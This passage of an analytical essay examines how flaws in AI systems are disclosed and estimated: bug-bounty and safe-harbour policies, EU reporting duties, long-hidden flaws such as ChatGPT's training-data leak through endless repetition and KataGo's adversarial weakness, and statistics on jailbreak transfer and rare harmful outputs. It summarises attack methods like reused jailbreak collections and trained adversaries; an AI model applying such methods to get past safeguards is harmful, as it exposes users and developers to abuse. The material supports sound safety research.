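That is a better reason to withhold a reward than to refuse a report, and OpenAI is one of eight companies that offer a separate, unpaid channel for AI problems. Google says it excludes jailbreaks because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and because preventing all of them may be impossible. The first reason is good when the danger is that one user might read another's data, but much weaker when the user wants instructions for harming someone else. Anthropic has extended its bug bounty to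 attacks on its models' safeguards, so companies can choose to pay for such reports.

Companies that pay for reports of AI flaws usually pay the same as for other vulnerabilities. Of the 33 bounty programmes with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same, nine paid more than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

Companies have often changed their disclosure policies years after the relevant research. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but Piao and colleagues found no company that explicitly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The researchers report a much shorter delay for prompt injection, based partly on a policy from the software company Asana that they date to 2020. That date is surprisingly early, because the first widely reported prompt injection attacks on language models came in 2022.

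Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported incidents involving these companies, but only 5% of the companies had policies that accepted reports about such problems. This comparison is limited because the incident database relies heavily on news stories, and a company can accept reports of AI flaws without mentioning them in its policy. For example, Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has fixed prompt injection flaws although its policy doesn't mention AI.

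### Protection for researchers

People who look for these flaws may also risk legal trouble. A company's terms of service can forbid reverse engineering or automatic data collection, and a researcher who sends a model thousands of test questions might break them. In a 2025 paper summarised by Longpre and Appel, 34 authors ask companies to offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against researchers unless there is evidence that they broke the company's rules for testing. The paper also proposes a central body that would pass reports to everyone affected and set suitable embargoes.

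Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mention AI and 18% of the others. Only about one in five of the 264 companies, including those without any policy, offered one. A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it, so a researcher who tests three companies' models needs one from each.

No company can protect a researcher from criminal law. This matters most for child sexual abuse material, because producing or possessing it is illegal in many places, whatever the person's intentions. A researcher who suspects that an image generator can make such images can't safely test the generator, save the images or attach them to a report. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and marked only the AI Incident Database as giving guidance on this, although Google's programme sends people to a separate channel for illegal content.

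If a reporter answers yes to FLARE-AI's third question, the system stops the normal submission and explains which authorities to contact. This keeps the material away from recipients who also aren't allowed to hold it, but it doesn't help a researcher confirm that the flaw exists. Thiel's team did confirm it for LAION-5B by matching against known images, but this method can't show whether a model can generate new ones.

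### When companies must report

Two European Union laws require companies to report certain problems to the authorities. One is the AI Act, whose Article 73 covers serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in medicine, hiring or critical infrastructure. The maker must report an incident within 15 days of learning about it, 10 days if somebody has died, and two days if it has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

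The Act originally set this duty to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Under that timetable, Article 73 would have little to apply to before those dates. Since 2 August 2025, makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents without undue delay.

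The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products sold in the EU, and its reporting duties start on 11 September 2026. A maker that learns attackers are using a vulnerability in its product must send a first warning within 24 hours and more details within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix or mitigation becoming available. A chatbot offered only as an online service may fall outside this law.

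If a researcher found the hidden sentence, the company would have to notify the authorities under the Cyber Resilience Act only if an attacker had used it, and under the AI Act only if it had caused a serious incident. FLARE-AI doesn't prepare reports for regulators, so a company that learns of such an attack or incident through FLARE-AI still has to file its own report.

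## What the cases share and what they suggest for learned systems

Companies and regulators can act only on flaws that somebody has found. The nine flaws in this table come from code, processors, datasets and learned weights:

| Flaw | Introduced | Found | How | Fixed | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash in OpenBSD's network code | 1998 | 2026 | A language model searched file by file | March 2026 | Nothing in updated systems |
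| Meltdown and Spectre | 2010 at the latest, perhaps 1995 | 2017 | Timing the cache after discarded work | Shielded from January 2018 | New variants of Spectre |
| Code execution in PyTorch's restricted mode | October 2022 | By January 2025 | Checking which file formats the mode accepted | January 2025 | Another flaw in the same mode |
| Abuse images in LAION-5B | March 2022 | 2023 | Matching against known images | August 2024 | Old copies and trained models |
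| Slurs as labels in 80 Million Tiny Images | 2006 or 2008 | 2020 | Reading the labels | Withdrawn in 2020 | Copies and derived datasets |
| Glitch tokens | 2019 | January 2023 | Asking models to repeat odd strings | No general fix | Similar tokens in other models |
| Reward code that read Claude's reasoning | Unpublished | By April 2026 | Unpublished | Mostly, by May 2026 | Possible effects on trained weights |
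| KataGo's blindness to rings | Between 2019 and 2022 | 2022 | Training a program to beat it | Partly, from December 2022 | New versions of the ring |
| Training data leaked by ChatGPT | November 2022 | July 2023 | Asking for endless repetition | Request blocked by November 2023 | Memorised text in the weights |

### Searches, tools and repairs

In most of these cases, many people used the system but hardly anybody was looking for that kind of flaw. OpenBSD is the clear exception, because its developers had audited their code for decades. Some people had also looked for abuse images in LAION-5B, but they lacked the means to recognise them. Most of the flaws didn't get in users' way, so users were unlikely to notice them.

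The OpenBSD, processor and KataGo flaws were each found after a new method was developed. For LAION-5B and ChatGPT, researchers applied existing techniques, image matching and text indexing, to very large collections. Finding the other four flaws required no new method. Someone could have found the slurs with a keyword search, the glitch tokens by testing 50,000 vocabulary entries, the PyTorch flaw by trying another file format, and the reward error by reading about a hundred samples. A flaw can therefore stay hidden for a long time because it is very hard to find or because nobody has tried an easy check.

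Only the repairs to OpenBSD and PyTorch removed the cause from every updated copy. Correcting Anthropic's reward code protects future models but doesn't change weights that are already trained, and withdrawing a dataset doesn't affect existing copies. OpenAI's filter and KataGo's extra training stopped the known attacks. Learned systems aren't the only ones this hard to repair, since Spectre has a similar history and involves no training. The OpenBSD and PyTorch repairs succeeded because the cause was in a few lines of code that the maker could replace.

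Nine well-documented cases can't show how common any of this is, especially since researchers tend to write more about flaws that resist repair.

### An argument from old software

The record of old flaws suggests an argument about learned systems:

1. Well-examined software and hardware contained serious flaws for years before anyone found them.
2. Learned systems are at least as hard to inspect.
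3. People have examined learned systems less.
4. So the learned systems in use today probably contain serious flaws that nobody has found.

This is an argument from a base rate, which means judging a new case by how often something happened in a known group. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes two ways such reasoning can fail: the known cases may be a poor sample of their group, or the new case may not belong to the group. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are, and a chatbot differs from OpenBSD much more than one operating system differs from another.

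Well-examined software can still contain old flaws. Vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects lasted about four years on average, and the OpenBSD vulnerability lasted almost three decades despite expert attention. But thorough searches can also leave little for later ones to find, as the single low-severity vulnerability in curl suggests.

Whether learned systems are harder to inspect depends on the method. Reading the weights reveals very little, and knowing exactly how a developer trained the model may not help much either. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started from small language models trained on 25 collections of text. Each collection had three training runs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. They then gave all the models the same safety training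 and tested each one on 3,212 jailbreak prompts, sending each prompt 20 times.

They compared how often each prompt succeeded against different models. A correlation of 1 would mean that two models had the same pattern of weaknesses. For models trained on the same text with different seeds, the correlation was 0.811, and using different text as well lowered it only to 0.779. They also repeated one run with its original seed on their own computers. The new models were barely more similar to the original than a model trained with a different seed. Someone with the complete data and training code, the nearest thing a model has to source code, therefore couldn't have predicted exactly which prompts would work. A correlation of 0.8 is still high, partly because all the models tend to refuse the plainest harmful requests and comply with the strongest jailbreaks.

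A model is often easier to test than an ordinary program. A tester can send a chatbot thousands of questions without understanding how it works, or train a second program to look for weaknesses, as researchers did with KataGo. So the premise about inspection is doubtful for weaknesses that an automated attacker can learn to exploit. It is much stronger for planted backdoors, because guessing even a five-token trigger could take billions of years.

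The premise about scrutiny was clearly true when Schneier (2020), in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, compared the field to the study of code-breaking in the 1990s. People knew very little about the security of these systems, and new defences soon failed. Since then, researchers, companies and millions of users have attacked chatbots, so a popular chatbot has probably been attacked more often than most programs ever are. Training pipelines and secret datasets have had far less outside scrutiny, because outsiders normally can't see them. An error that affected one training episode in twelve could go unreported at Anthropic for months.

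Schneier also expected most attackers to attack the ordinary software around a model, since breaking into a computer is easier than defeating the mathematics. The flaws in PyTorch and the inference servers fit that prediction. Prompt injection fits it less well, because the attacker only has to put text where the model will read it.

The conclusion is therefore most convincing for training pipelines, unpublished data and backdoors. It is still plausible for weaknesses that people can reach through a chat window, but the premises are weaker there. In both cases, the argument doesn't show how many flaws are hidden or how serious they are.

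### Reasons for doubt

Famous old bugs are known for their age, so 27 years is not good evidence of how long ordinary flaws stay hidden. The four-year average is better evidence because it comes from 5,436 vulnerabilities that nobody selected for their age. That average is probably too low, because truncation leaves out the flaws that stay hidden longest.

Many flaws in old code may also have survived because hardly anyone had searched for them. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Such faults can remain for decades without any expert having searched the code and missed them. But experts had searched OpenBSD, and FFmpeg was among the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world. Where neglect does explain why flaws lasted, the explanation applies equally to training pipelines that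 nobody outside the company has seen.

Popular models also have far more users than most old programs had, and they face automated attackers. Users are good at exposing frequent, visible failures, such as Chinese characters in an English answer, but much worse at exposing failures that are rare, look like ordinary mistakes or need a strange input. People used ChatGPT for more than a billion hours without noticing that it could reproduce training data. Automated attackers can find strange inputs, but each one searches only for the kind of failure that its designers reward it for finding.

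A related objection is that people find many flaws in models within days of release. Some of these are new exploits for an old vulnerability. When researchers manipulated the Atlas browser soon after its release in 2025, they used prompt injection, which people had known about for three years. Flaws found quickly are also a poor guide to the ones that remain, because people find the easy ones first.

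The most serious objection is that using AI to search for flaws may stop them from surviving for decades, because defenders could search new systems thoroughly and fix what they find before a backlog builds up. This would work best if defenders found the same flaws as attackers. Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which appears on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year can expect to find one bug. A defender with 10 million hours finds thousands, but the chance that they include the attacker's bug is only about 1% with these numbers, not the 10% Anderson gives.

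Suppose AI lets the defender do a hundred times as much testing, or a billion hours a year. The defender then finds 63% of all the bugs, probably including the one the attacker found. But if the attacker's testing also grows a hundredfold, the attacker finds about 100 bugs, and the defender misses about 37 of them. More testing on both sides can therefore leave the attacker better off, at least for a while.

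Anderson mentions ways around this problem. One fix may remove many bugs that share a cause, or designers may make the security-critical part small enough to search completely. Nobody has found such a fix for prompt injection, but limiting what an agent can do reduces the part that has to be secure.

### How many flaws surface in a year of service

Suppose a company replaces a model after one year, and its flaws stay hidden for four years on average, as in the open-source projects. The share that people find while the model is in service is

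1 − e^(−1/4) = 22%

The other 78% of flaws are still hidden when the company retires the model. If its weights aren't public, outsiders can no longer look for them, and most will never appear in any record.

Nobody has measured the mean hidden period for learned systems, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Mean hidden period | Found within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
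| 3 months | 98% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 year | 63% | 86% | 98% |
| 2 years | 39% | 63% | 86% |
| 4 years | 22% | 39% | 63% |
| 10 years | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 20 years | 5% | 10% | 18% |

For people to find 90% of a model's flaws within a year, flaws would have to stay hidden for about five months on average. The leak in ChatGPT stayed hidden for seven months and the weakness in KataGo for three to four years. Two cases are too few to establish an average, and including flaws that nobody has found yet would raise it.

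The estimate also assumes that models don't inherit flaws from their predecessors, but they can. If a flaw persists unchanged through four yearly models, people have four years to find it instead of one. With a mean discovery time of four years, this raises the chance of discovery from 22% to 63%. Users are also exposed to the flaw for longer.

Suppose instead that each yearly model has 100 new flaws, that the company fixes every flaw people find, and that 80% of those still hidden pass to the next model. After several generations, the number of hidden flaws at launch, H, settles where

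H = 100 + 0.8 × 0.779H, so H ≈ 265

Each new model starts with 265 hidden flaws, and people find about 59 of them during the year. About 165 of the remaining 206 or so pass to the next model, which adds 100 of its own. If models inherited no flaws, each would start with 100 hidden flaws and people would find 22. A company that finds a steady 59 flaws a year might think it was keeping up, even though every new model still starts with 265.

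How many of an earlier model's flaws a successor inherits probably depends on whether the two share the same pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. Chang and colleagues safety-trained two copies of the same pretrained model, with the examples in a different order for each. The two models had nearly identical weaknesses, with a correlation of 0.984. The jailbreak template that worked best on one also worked best on the other in 67% of pairs, compared with 27% when the models came from separate pretraining runs on the same data.

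New pretraining protected the models less than that drop suggests. The researchers took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on another. The prompts succeeded 99.4% as often if the two models shared their pretraining, and 93.1% as often if they shared only the data. An attacker could therefore reuse most of an old collection of jailbreaks. But the models were small and the experiment covered only jailbreaks, so we can't tell from it whether 80% is a realistic rate of inheritance for flaws in general.

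The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that developers remove every flaw that people find. KataGo's developer and OpenAI didn't manage to do that, so a successor can inherit known flaws as well as hidden ones.

### What a clean record proves

A developer may test a model thousands of times without seeing a serious failure. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, discuss the same situation in surgery, where some surgeons were reporting series of operations without a single death. If an event has not occurred in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. This "rule of three" comes from asking which probability p would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

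(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 clean test conversations, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%. That would mean 300 failures a day in a product that handles a million conversations daily. A developer would need three million clean conversations to bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to one in a million.

A model that answers a harmful question safely once may give a harmful answer the next time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked several models 313 harmful questions without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions. Over 10,000 randomly sampled answers per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

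Collecting 10,000 answers to every question takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also developed a method that needs fewer. They made an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity, collected answers from that version, and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to give it. For example, if half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the original model is on average 5,000 times less likely to give those answers, the original model's rate of harmful answers is one in 10,000. The method can estimate probabilities of about that size from 500 answers. But harmless rewording of a question could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording may be far off for another.

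Littlewood and Strigini studied how long a program that has not failed yet is likely to keep working. For an observer with no prior opinion about its reliability, they derive

chance of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

where t₀ is the number of failure-free hours so far. After 1,000 such hours, the program has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failing, but only a 10% chance of running for another 9,000. The usual requirement for critical systems in airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. To have even odds of a billion failure-free hours, this observer would first have to watch a billion hours go by, which is about 114,000 years for a single copy.

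A popular chatbot accumulates those hours much faster because many copies run at once. The hours count only if somebody notices the failures and the model stays the same, so a company that replaces its model every year restarts the total each time.

A good record with earlier models is only weak evidence that the next one is safe. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer again has no prior opinion, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five safe models, the sixth still has a 14% chance of being unsafe. Littlewood and Strigini think such calculations are probably optimistic, because a new product is rarely similar enough to the old ones. This concern applies particularly to a model with abilities its predecessors lacked.

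### Estimating what testers have not seen

When tests do reveal failures, the rarest ones contain information about those that have not appeared yet. The mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed an estimate that uses only the kinds of event seen exactly once:

chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / number of observations

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies this to fuzzing by comparing a fuzzer to an ecologist collecting insects in a rainforest. Each generated input is an insect, and each path through the program is a species. Böhme ran a fuzzer on libjpeg-turbo, a library for reading images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had seen 447 paths exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about seven in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, it had seen only 95 paths exactly once,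 and the estimate had fallen below one in a million. No input had crashed the program, and a first crash would have to take a new path, so the estimate is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes a crash.

*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) uses observations from ordinary users instead of a fuzzer. If 10,000 test sessions include 20 kinds of failure that each occurred once, the next user has about a 0.2% chance of meeting a new kind. This estimate, which the paper calls an upper bound, is one only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true value 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of samples. The method has been tested only on simulated data.

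For a learned system, testers also have to decide when two failures are of the same kind. If every version of KataGo's ring counts as one kind, players have seen it many times, so it adds nothing to the estimate. If each shape counts as its own kind, there may be dozens of kinds that players have seen only once.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. For each test question, they measured the probability, however small, that the model would give a harmful answer. They examined how the highest probabilities grew as the number of questions increased. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one question in n reaches. They assumed that −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold, and fitted this trend to the ten riskiest questions in the test.

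For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 questions produces a harmful answer with probability 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest of 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, from −8 to −4. If it keeps halving, the riskiest of 10,000 questions will produce a harmful answer 1% of the time, and the riskiest of 100,000 will do so 10% of the time. A test of 1,000 questions would almost certainly show no harmful answers, but if the trend continued, a larger deployment would produce them frequently.

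Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one particular harmful text, which is easier to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer. They also checked forecasts only for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test, but popular models receive billions of questions.

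### Why these limits fail against an attacker

All of these methods give probabilities for inputs from a particular source, such as ordinary users or a fuzzer, and a different source can give very different probabilities. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generated prompts from random numbers with the help of a second language model, then estimated how often the prompts caused extremely long or repetitive answers. They estimated the probability of rare events in steps. If one answer in ten passes a certain length, and one in ten of those passes a greater length, then one answer in a hundred passes the greater length. The method needed as few as 200 queries, but the estimates varied substantially when a different language model supplied the prompts. The researchers warn that the results don't show how often such answers occur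 in real use.

An attacker doesn't have to draw inputs from any of these sources. Even if the rule of three bounds the failure rate at one in a million ordinary conversations, some sentence may still make the model fail every time, and an attacker who knows that sentence can use it at will. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure applies only to the conditions of the test. KataGo had played millions of games before it faced an opponent trained to beat it, and it lost 97% of its games against that opponent.

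The Good–Turing estimate has the same limitation, as Böhme notes, because it covers only inputs that the fuzzer can generate. If users never send the kind of text that an attacker sends, their reports contain no information about it. The estimate can fail even without an attacker if the search adapts to its results. Many fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new code and build on them, which makes some errors more likely to appear as the search continues. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that standard estimates then substantially understate the remaining risk. An engineer who relied on them might stop far too early, because reaching the intended level of safety could take many times longer. Böhme and colleagues developed corrections for these fuzzers, but a human attacker can also change the whole method of attack.

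Jones and colleagues assume in their forecasts that attackers don't adapt and that future questions resemble those in the test. OpenAI's trained attacker succeeded against GPT-5.1 far more often than human testers did, so a forecast based on the human attempts could have badly underestimated the risk from automated attacks.

A developer can still measure how much computing an attack takes, as researchers did for KataGo after its nine rounds of defensive training. Such a test gives a useful limit on what attackers with a similar method and similar computing can do, but someone with more computing or a better method may still succeed.
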